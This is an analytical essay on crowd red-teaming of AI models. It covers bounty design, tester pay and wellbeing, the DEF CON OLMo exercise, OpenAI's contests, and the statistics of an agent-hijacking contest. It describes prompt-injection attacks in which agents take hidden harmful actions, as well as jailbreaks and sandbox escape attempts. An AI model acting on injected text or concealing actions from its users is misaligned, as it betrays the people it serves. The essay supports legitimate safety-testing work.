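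Bounties also attract people who submit weak reports in the hope that one will pay, and AI has made such reports very easy to write. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one. GitHub's bounty covers ordinary software, but a developer who pays people to find failures in a model would have the same problem, since someone must check each report.

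A first-finder rule discourages duplicates and encourages people to try targets that nobody has beaten. In Singapore in 2026, the first person to solve a task earned the most points, and the value fell as others solved it. The maximum was 450 points for an easy task and 500 for a hard one, so testers had little reason to start with the hard ones. A first-finder rule can also keep the developer from learning how easy a failure is to find. A failure that 40 people find is probably an easy one to find, but testers who expect no reward for being second may never report it.

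Ranking testers can draw enormous effort from people who think they might win, but it can also lead everyone else to stop. The UK AISI and Gray Swan contest reduced this problem by offering several kinds of prize. The ten leaders won about $53,700 of the $171,800 available, but only $10,000 of their winnings was for final positions, and the person who earned the most came fourth. Other prizes went to the first person to make a particular model misbehave in a particular way, and to newcomers for their first success. Testers could also win money for showing that a model refused harmless requests, which kept a model that refused everything from looking perfect.

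Scoring rules can affect the findings. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, testers earned three points for producing a stereotype with one prompt, but only one point if it took three prompts. IMDA wanted short examples that it could turn into an automated test, and 86.1% of the accepted submissions took only one prompt. IMDA treats this as a sign that stereotypes are easy to produce. That may be true, but the scoring also gave testers a strong reason to avoid longer conversations, where other failures might have appeared.

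### OpenAI's bounties

Paying by severity makes sense when some failures can do far more damage than others. For a similar reason, Beat the Machine paid larger bonuses for confident errors. Software companies have long paid for bug reports this way. OpenAI's *Bug Bounty Program* originally offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws, and OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*).

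The company increased its rewards again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000 before bonuses, which can raise the total to $172,000.

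The bonuses address some of the problems with simpler payment rules. OpenAI multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, such as one with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug. This gives people a reason to send one careful report instead of many weak ones. Regular contributors can move up through five loyalty tiers, and short campaigns have separate bonus money for testing new features, which might otherwise get little attention.

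These amounts are for security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other customers' data, and most of the failures in the earlier experiments would not qualify. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI's original bounty excluded model safety issues at launch because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI later added the separate Safety Bug Bounty, which paid up to $7,500 for flaws in products such as its browser and coding agent, according to the technology journalist Quinn. The security bounty paid up to $100,000 at the time, so a researcher who could do both kinds of work would have had a good financial reason to choose security.

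Someone also has to decide what counts as severe on a severity scale. Slightly worse medical advice from a chatbot in Khmer might do more total harm than a dramatic flaw that only an expert could exploit, but no single report of it would look critical. OpenAI can also hire people to look for problems that a bounty wouldn't motivate them to find. The same week it raised its rewards, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff for an internal search for weaknesses.

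### What testers earn

Prizes that look generous can pay very little per hour. The $171,800 in the UK AISI and Gray Swan contest comes to $2.77 for each success, or less than ten cents for each attempt. If an attempt took one minute, the average would be below $6 an hour. That is more than the roughly $1.50 an hour that Challenge.AI's testers earned, but less than the US federal minimum wage. Only 161 of the thousands who took part won anything.

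Many people will test a model because they enjoy it or want to help. At DEF CON, about 2,500 people lined up before the doors opened on the first day, even though the only prizes were three graphics cards worth $4,500 each. But a developer who relies on unpaid volunteers will mostly recruit people with time to spare. A contest can also offer career rewards, such as the fast-tracked job interviews given to the leaders of the UK AISI and Gray Swan contest.

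Contests and bounties don't pay testers for unsuccessful searches. As models improve, each success takes more attempts, so testers do more unpaid work. Unless the rewards rise as quickly, skilled people will earn less for their time and some will leave, which could help explain the shrinking pool that Fredrikson describes. Developers would then lose testers just as the remaining failures become harder to find.

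The $38 that Kim and colleagues paid works out to $15 to $19 an hour, including time for training and interviews. Testers earned this even if they found nothing. For most crowd tests, I expect guaranteed pay for time plus a bonus for new or serious failures to work better than either one alone, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

### The cost of producing disturbing material

Testers who look for hateful or violent replies have to read them, and some find the work upsetting. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Researchers have documented mental health problems among moderators. Unlike moderators, testers help create the material they read, often by playing a role in a conversation with the model. They then write down how harmful the result was and start again. Many testers and moderators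 are not full-time employees of the companies they work for, so they may lack benefits that cover mental healthcare.

Kim and colleagues measured these effects in their 20 testers, who were trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves. The testers filled in questionnaires just before and after the 45 minutes of testing. Their distress rose by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities and thought less of their group. Their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly.

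Five of the 20 testers reacted in ways that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and found herself accepting the insults instead of contesting them. Others felt ashamed or thought their future might not turn out well. But in interviews, testers also said the work gave them a sense of agency because they were helping to protect other people from the same treatment.

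The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the testing was harder on these testers than it would have been on outsiders. It also measured distress only on the day of testing. None of the testers later reported lasting distress, but the researchers had taken unusual care. They warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions. Afterwards, the testers took a break with a guided breathing exercise and received information about free counselling. A company that hires contractors to do similar work every day, without these precautions, could easily see worse effects.

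Screening may exclude the people who know the most about a particular kind of abuse. The payment rule affects how freely testers can stop. Kim and colleagues' testers could stop at any time and still receive the full $38, and one stopped ten minutes early. A tester paid only for each hateful reply would give up earnings by stopping.

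## Setting the scope, giving access and judging reports

Testers who are paid for each failure they find need to know what the developer will count as one. Before the test starts, the developer also has to choose which version of the system the testers will use and who will rule on disputes. The organisers of a 2024 exercise at DEF CON made all three decisions in advance but still had to change their rules after half a day of judging.

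The 2023 challenge at DEF CON collected single examples of models misbehaving. For 2024, AI Village, the volunteer group behind both events, wanted something closer to professional testing. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days testing OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and filed 200 reports. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, calls the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the one before.

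### What counted as a flaw

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, so a model can have a flaw even if nobody attacks it. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The lawyers weren't trying to break the chatbot, but the errors harmed their clients and the courts.

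Testers can show that a model departs from its purpose only if that purpose is written down. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model and lists its test scores, but readers can't learn what the model is for from scores alone. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, from the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), presents a statement of intended uses as the part that such cards lack. Ai2 worked with DSRI, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, to add one to the model card for OLMo. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter, WildGuard, blocked harmful ones. They deliberately made these claims too broad so that testers would have plenty to disprove.

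AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested that testers could start by picking a use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measuring where the answers were unsafe. They could also look for groups of people that existing tests didn't cover, such as the Māori.

Testers had to show that the model failed unusually often on a clearly defined kind of request, not just that it gave one bad answer. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that a model that behaves properly 99% of the time still fails once in every 100 attempts on average, so anyone can find a failure by trying often enough.

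Showing that a filter fails more often than a card implies takes more examples than most people expect. Suppose the card implies that 10% of harmful requests get past the filter, and a tester finds that 20% of hers do. If she tried 20 requests and the card were right, four or more would still get through by luck about 13% of the time. If she tried 100, the chance of 20 or more getting through would fall to about 0.2%. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that anyone reporting a bad output include how often it appears for relevant prompts.

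The judges graded reports on three scales, set out in AI Village's *Rubric*. For "significance", they asked whether the report described a violation that called for a change to the card or the model. For "evidence", they asked whether the tester had enough well-chosen examples. For "consistency", they compared the finding with published tests. They preferred findings that no test covered, and wanted stronger proof for findings that contradicted a test. For example, the published test for cybercrime covered only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so a tester would find it easier to satisfy the judges with a finding about another kind of cybercrime.

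### The path of one report

Dustin Farley was at his first DEF CON and had used AI mainly for creative projects. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls submitting his first reports through a website run by the security company Dreadnode. The panel replied that he seemed to have found something, but that he should quote the part of the model card he was disproving and compare the failure rate it gave with the one he had found. Farley went to the judges' table and asked what a model card was. He then added nine examples and the percentage of wrong responses, and resubmitted.

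Four of his reports had earned small bounties by the time the room closed. The panel had already raised the bounty to $500 for a report that justified changing the card, and had added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. When the judges reviewed all the reports again under the new rules, they paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Testers could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them.

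That night Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and filed a new report at 3 a.m. The panel asked for more data. His 500 results mainly showed how reliably each of the 20 prompts worked, and he needed more prompts to show that a whole category was affected. On Saturday, staff from UK AISI taught him to run prompts in bulk, and he sent a larger set that included his failed attempts. After another round of revisions, the panel accepted the report and paid him $500. It also amended the card, which had given a 90% refusal rate for malicious requests, to warn that altering a prompt in a particular way could reduce the rate to between 66% and 72%.

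Farley earned two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for his body of work. The total, $2,350, matches what a "security engineer" earned in McGregor and colleagues' account. They write that the engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for jailbreaks, but that he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the higher standard that followed.

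Another tester, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. A reader could reasonably take "all common uses" to include legal advice, so the panel changed the card to exclude it. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because the panel changed the card during the event but not the model, and a lawyer who never reads the card will get the same answers as before.

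### How many reports the panel accepted

McGregor and colleagues give the total paid, $7,400, but not the number of accepted reports. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON's review of that year's convention, gives the total as $7,850, shared among 48 people. If each of the 47 people other than Farley had at least one accepted report of their own, then, counting Farley's nine, the panel accepted at least 56 of the 200 reports, or 28%.

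Far fewer reports can have met the higher standard. By the larger total, the other 47 people received $5,500 between them. If each got at least $50, they can have received no more than seven $500 bounties. With Farley's two, that makes at most nine reports, or fewer than one in 20, that convinced the panel the card had to change.

### Why judging was slow

In Challenge.AI, five validators could each label a sentence in a few seconds. The OLMo panel had to assess an argument and the data behind it, a task McGregor and colleagues compare to a small peer review. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the tester had given one example of a known weakness instead of showing a systematic failure.

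Spot checks also turned up several reports whose data didn't support their conclusions. The judges could catch this because the software recorded every prompt and reply, so testers couldn't submit only the failures and hide the cases where the model had behaved well. But testers couldn't label each reply as, say, safe or unsafe. They had to describe their judgments in free text, and the automated scores on offer caused more confusion than they removed. McGregor and colleagues think a labelling tool would have been the most valuable addition. The organisers had planned the event in three months and put it together from four existing pieces of software.

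Some disputes were about what counts as harm. The right response to a request can depend on why the user is asking, and a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and welcome in another. The panel could consult legal experts nearby. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because hackers have similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. A developer whose testers include nurses, accountants and farmers will need judges who know those fields. If the developer can't find such judges for a use, McGregor and colleagues advise excluding that use from the card and training the model to decline such requests.

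They also recommend keeping the small bounty for single examples, because it encouraged beginners, but limiting how much anyone can earn from it. They recommend a report template, a public list of successful reports and a reputation system that filters out people who keep sending bad ones. Farley also asked for a clear example report.

The panel had limited independence because its members came from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes and were ruling on complaints about their own work. According to AI Village, testers could appeal to independent experts, and volunteers at the event helped them argue their case. Dreadnode has since published a dataset of about 121,000 entries from the event, so outsiders can check the rulings. Ai2 had invited the criticism, but a company about to launch a product has a stronger motive to reject an inconvenient report, and its testers would have more need of an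 independent appeal.

### The objection about documentation

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village and is one of McGregor's co-authors, drew a harsher conclusion. In the Almanack, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", he argues that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible". A tester can't report a departure from intended behaviour without knowing what the developer intended, and Cattell finds that documentation of this is fragmented and missing from most model cards. The tests listed in the cards mainly address researchers' technical questions and leave out many of the models' intended uses. Even the largest companies can't afford test sets that cover every use, so there will always be failures that nobody thought to test for.

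Cattell wants developers to first state a model's intended uses and restrictions, and to back these with tests in standard formats. Outsiders would then report faults in the tests as well as the model.

The OLMo exercise met part of this objection. Because everyone worked from one card, Farley could show that a specific number in it was misleading. But some of the fragmentation remained. Ai2 had disclaimed legal advice in a separate document that the testers never received. While reading reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When the filter flagged a request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal itself. The card didn't mention this because its writers didn't know about it.

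The tests behind the card were also a weak point. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* acknowledges that the organisers had assumed these tests were reliable, but then realised that faulty tests could give false assurance about a model. For the next event, they planned to pay people to find gaps and errors in the tests.

Cattell himself doubts that the OLMo design could work for a whole industry. In his essay *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, he concludes that judging reports against a documented "contract" doesn't scale. A report that reveals a missing category requires changes to the card and the tests, while one that reveals a mistake in a test requires changes to the test and the model. He proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, modelled on the software industry's list of weaknesses. Developers would tick the ones they support. He admits that this would be a huge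 undertaking.

Testers can recognise some failures without documentation of how the model is meant to behave. People didn't need a model card to know that GPT-4o shouldn't encourage users to stop taking their medication, and testers in Singapore worked out for themselves which stereotypes mattered in their countries. Documentation matters most in cases like legal advice, where reasonable people disagree about whether the model should answer at all. If the documentation is poor, the organiser can also define what counts as a failure herself.

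### Open-ended and narrow tasks

OpenAI ran a test of this narrower kind in September 2025. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its questions about biological and chemical hazards. Testers knew exactly what they had to do, and judges had only ten answers to check for each entry, but OpenAI could expect to learn very little about anything outside those questions.

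The company had set a much more open task the month before. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The same day it opened a three-week contest with ten prizes of $50,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) asked each team for up to five flaws that nobody had reported before. The nine suggested topics included deception, sabotage and behaving differently when tested. Judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method.

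A duplicate of a known flaw scored 0 for novelty, and a substantially new one scored 5. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objected that it was unclear which flaws were already known, or whether anyone had dealt with them. A team could spend three weeks on a flaw without being able to check whether OpenAI had already found it internally. Teams also kept their entries private until the deadline, so they couldn't tell whether a rival had found the same thing. OpenAI could have listed the known kinds of flaw without the working attacks, which it might reasonably hesitate to publish. OLMo's testers could at least compare their findings with the published tests.

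Deception was also hard to judge. The rules defined it as knowingly producing falsehoods to achieve a goal. A judge can check that a statement is false, but it's much harder to establish that the model knew it was false. A score of 5 for breadth required harm to millions of users, which judges would largely have to guess for a newly released model. Seven judges made these decisions. Three were from OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Weedon also asked how OpenAI would use the findings, since a contest can produce a long list of flaws without anyone fixing them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) promised a public report and a set of test data based on the validated findings.

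*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), published by MCML, a German research centre with a team near the top, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. That is about one ranked entry for every ten participants, although some worked in teams. The task required evidence that others could reproduce, which probably put many people off.

An open task doesn't guarantee a wide search either. OLMo's testers could have challenged almost any use of a language model, but the vast majority of their reports concerned the content filter. DEF CON attracts people who enjoy getting past barriers, and the organisers had given them little direction. A developer who wants to hear about bad medical advice should probably ask for it specifically, and keep a smaller part of the budget for finding problems no one anticipated.

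Narrow rules can exclude real problems too. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report of agent hijacking only if the tester can reproduce the attack at least half the time. This makes reports quick to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though such an attack would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

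### Which version of the system testers receive

| Exercise | What testers received | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2024 | Model with its filter | Visitors to DEF CON |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | Downloadable model | The public, through Kaggle |
| GPT-5 bio bounty, 2025 | Released model with its safeguards | Vetted applicants under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Gray Swan's public Arena | Models with safeguards | The public |
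| Gray Swan's private arenas | Models sometimes without safeguards | Vetted testers under a nondisclosure agreement |

A developer who wants to know what customers will encounter should give testers the full product. The drawback is that failures are harder to trace, because they may come from the model, the filter or the connection between them. With OLMo, many reports reflected how the organisers had set up the WildGuard filter, which the testers couldn't see. Testing the model without the filter is more useful for finding out what would happen if the filter failed. Results from the two versions aren't interchangeable, so a report should always name the version tested.

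Open-weight models need testing without safeguards, because people who download one can retrain it or run it without any filter. OpenAI let contestants examine the inside of gpt-oss-20b but not alter it, so the contest didn't cover retraining, one of the main risks of releasing a model this way. The company had studied that risk itself by retraining the larger gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity, and three independent groups of experts had reviewed its method. The contest also began only after the release, so if an entrant had found a serious danger, OpenAI could have fixed the next model but couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

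Gray Swan divides its testers by how much damage they could do. Kahn reports that every model in the public Arena has safeguards, but models in the private arenas run for AI companies sometimes don't. An agent might also escape its simulated environment and act on real websites. Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of these environments, and the company monitors what the agents do. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

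Nondisclosure agreements make it easier to test unreleased models, but they also make the results harder to trust. The agreement in OpenAI's bio bounty covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications, so outsiders can't check whether the judges were fair or the repairs worked. Other developers may also not hear about a flaw that their own models share. Publishing everything has risks too. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that people can exploit a published flaw before the developer fixes it, and they leave open how long a developer should have. Publishing after a fixed delay would be a sensible compromise for most flaws.

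Each extra tester also raises the risk of a leak before release. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten testers and about 95% with 300. The real chances are unknown, but leaks do happen. According to one sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss, details of the model had appeared online in the preceding days. In that conversation, the model finds an article describing its own design. OpenAI doesn't say where the details came from, and they may have had nothing to do with testing.

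A developer can limit what a leak would reveal. If testers use the model through a website, they can copy its replies but not the model itself. The developer can also hide the model's name, as the organisers did at DEF CON in 2023. A small vetted group could test the most sensitive version first, and a larger crowd could then try the product with its safeguards on.

### Exercises run with public bodies

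Small companies that build products on other firms' models may not be able to afford any of this. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that public bodies should help by recruiting testers from across a country and matching them with developers who want their products tested. The paper describes three such exercises from late 2024, including Singapore's challenge on cultural stereotypes. All three involved the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

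Another test was part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which 457 people enrolled. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors or produce nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The wider pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

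The pilot's design avoids much of Cattell's objection. NIST gave testers a set of "red lines" that an application shouldn't cross, so nobody had to work out the developer's intentions from scattered documents. The spoiler task was especially suited to the public, since anyone who has seen a film can recognise a spoiler and a leaked one does little damage. It is less clear how much the task can teach a developer about how a model handles dangerous requests, because companies train their models heavily to refuse those, and a model that gives away endings may be much better at withholding other information.

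NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines red teaming with model testing, to confirm that an application can do what its developer claims, and field testing, to see how people use it normally. Unlike red teaming, field testing can show how often ordinary users run into a failure.

For the third exercise, Humane Intelligence invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers in the online round to a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. The organisers used set criteria to select four owners of AI models who had applied to have their products tested. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories from NIST's list of AI risks. They also judged whether the list was useful as a guide to testing.

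The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says around 40 testers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. But the results never came out, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues describe the sponsor only as an undisclosed US government partner and give little detail about what the testers found.

Involving the public therefore doesn't guarantee that the results will be published. NIST did publish a report on its wider pilot in November 2025 and, in September 2026, a planning manual for similar evaluations. Before the OLMo exercise began, AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and model reply, and other organisers could do the same.

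## What the number of failures found says about the model

Even when organisers publish every report, the number of failures found doesn't show how often the model fails. A model's failure rate depends on the inputs it is given, and in a crowd test the testers choose those inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated red teaming. A search that moves towards inputs that cause failures can show where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are.

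Testers also differ in skill and stop when they like. Suppose an expert succeeds on 10% of attempts and a beginner on 1%. If the expert makes 1,000 attempts and the beginner makes 100, they will have about 101 successes between them, a rate of 9.2%. If the expert stops after 100 attempts and the beginner makes 1,000, they will have about 20, a rate of 1.8%, even though the model and the testers are the same.

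Averaging testers' personal success rates can overstate how often attempts succeed. Suppose every tester has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and leaves after their first success. Those who succeed on their first attempt have a personal rate of 100%. The average of the personal rates is about 26%, although total successes divided by total attempts is still about 10%. Testers leaving early may partly explain why the average tester's rate in the Challenge.AI experiment was higher than the overall rate.

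### One competition, several success rates

The contest described by Dziemian and colleagues in March 2026 illustrates how much the denominator matters. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the tester controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, the tester succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

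Testers could try something, see how the agent responded, and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging.

| What counts as an attempt | Number | Success rate with 8,648 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every input tried on a model | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Only those submitted for judging | 67,634 | 12.8% |

The failure rate among submissions is four times the rate among all attempts because testers submitted only a quarter of their attempts, choosing them after seeing the results. Beat the Machine's 27% for hate speech was also a share of submissions, so the comparable figure is 12.8%.

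Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts as their denominator, which is the better choice for measuring how hard a model is to fool. But even with that settled, there is more than one way to compare two models. The table shows the least and most vulnerable models in the contest. (The scenario figures leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.)

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
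| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Known successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable by the first measure and about three times as vulnerable by the second. The first measure is more useful to a company that expects occasional, unskilled attacks, and the second to one that expects someone to keep trying until something works. A figure of 35% on the second measure is uncomfortably high.

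For the last row, the researchers collected 2,679 attacks that had fooled at least one model and ran them against every model. Gemini no longer had the highest failure rate. Qwen3 VL 235B failed on 53% of the attacks and Nova 1 Premier on 51%. Most of the attacks came from tests of the more vulnerable models, which had produced more successful attacks. Attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so a larger share of them would have raised almost every model's failure rate.

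Success rates also varied by scenario. Testers succeeded on 4.8% of attempts against agents that used software tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini's rate on the screen tasks was 16.2%. Three other models couldn't process images and skipped those tasks, so their overall rates cover a different mix of tasks.

The number of tries per target can also make results misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one way of attacking a model scored 89% and another 31%. The first got 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second got only one try. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A developer who tests an old model with one try per request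 and a new model with ten could easily conclude that the new model is less safe when it is safer.

### Making models easier to compare

The contest hid the models' names, so testers could not pick a target by its reputation. Each tester saw a different set of random aliases in alphabetical order, and the first was the default, so testers who never changed it worked on a model chosen more or less at random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 different testers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and how many people tried it.

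Even when models' names are hidden, testers can discover which alias is easiest to fool and stay with it. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round, when testers had already had practice. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning on most models to put them on equal terms, but left it on for three, including Gemini. They later tested one model, Kimi K2, both ways and found it somewhat easier to fool with reasoning off.

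Automated judges applied the same rules to every submission. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 against written criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Most scenarios used both. This avoids the problem of one tired judge being stricter than another, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship:

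measured rate = (share of real successes accepted) × (true rate) + (share of failed attempts wrongly accepted) × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two models each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge tends to overcount the first model's failures and undercount the second's.

Wrong acceptances matter most for models that rarely fail. If 0.5% of attempts really succeed, and the judge accepts all of those plus 1% of the rest, the measured success rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate. The effect was probably smaller in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, because testers submitted only a quarter of their attempts and a fixed program checked the action in nearly every scenario.

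A judge can also correctly detect that a model answered a request but be wrong to count the answer as a failure, because not every request in a test set is one the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities in a widely used set labelled harmful. They found that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have had a 100% failure rate, even though only one answer clearly broke the rules.

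The uncertainty about how another crowd would do is much larger than the contest's published margins of error. For agents that use tools, the 95% interval around 4.82% runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about what 90,000 independent attempts would give. But the attempts weren't independent, since a small group of people made most of them and often repeated themselves.

### Why the results are an upper bound

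Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks of this type, because testers had more help than a real attacker would. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone sending a malicious email would normally have to guess what the agent was doing and what it could do. The organisers also asked for outside filters to be switched off, so customers may have protection that the tested models lacked.

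The rates are a reasonable "upper bound" on the share of ordinary attacks that would succeed, but not on what a determined expert could manage. They average over beginners and experts, and testers had only one turn with the agent, so they couldn't adjust their approach as a conversation went on. The rates also don't measure how often attacks happen. If one email in 100,000 contains an attack and 3% of attacks work, attacks will hijack an agent about three times in every ten million emails.

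The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, helped design the analysis and will receive data from the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that testers fooled every model at least once and that the models differed sharply. Both conclusions hold up well. One real success against each model is enough to establish the first, however many attempts were made. Judge error or uneven effort might explain a difference in success rates between 1.0% and 1.3%, but is unlikely to explain one between 0.5% and 8.5%. CAISI also notes that more capable models weren't consistently harder to fool, so a developer can't assume that a smarter model will need less testing.

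### Why successes kept rising

For every model, testers' successes rose roughly in proportion to their attempts, with no sign that the model was running out of failures after the first few thousand attempts.

The straight line can't show that testers kept discovering new weaknesses, because the researchers deleted a repeated attack on the same model and scenario only if its text was exactly the same. An attack resubmitted with one comma changed counted as new.

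If a tester finds one trick that works about one time in 30 and spends the contest rewording it, after 3,000 attempts she will have about 100 successes, all from one weakness. Her successes plotted against attempts will still form a straight line. Something similar happened among the 2,679 successful attacks the researchers collected, where one person had written 63 that were nearly identical. Together, those 63 worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models' lines also became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that testers had found something effective and were reusing it.

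To find out whether new weaknesses kept appearing, the researchers would have to group successes by the weakness behind them and plot the number of groups against the number of attempts. After the contest, they sorted the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies, but a strategy describes what the tester did, and several strategies may exploit the same weakness.

### When testers find nothing

A test that finds no failures is easy to over-interpret. Surgeons have the same problem when they report that an operation has had no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

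The rule takes only a few steps to derive. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a lucky run happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

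After 3,000 independent trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million uses of the model would produce 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 100,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%. Missed failures raise it too. If validators notice only half of all failures, the limit after a test that finds none doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

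The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failing, and that the inputs are a random sample of those the model will get in use. Crowd tests violate all three assumptions. A tester who rewords one idea 3,000 times has run closer to one trial than to 3,000. Testers also learn, so their later attempts differ from their earlier ones, and they choose their inputs instead of sampling them at random.

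These problems can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. If none of 3,000 varied and skilful attempts makes the model fail, its failure rate on ordinary requests of the same kind may be well under 0.1%. But if all the testers wrote in English, their results are very weak evidence of how the model behaves in Khmer, however many attempts they made. The rule of three is safest for a separate test on randomly sampled requests.

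### The chance that the next failure is new

When a test has found failures, a developer will want to know whether more testing would turn up anything different. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (all findings)

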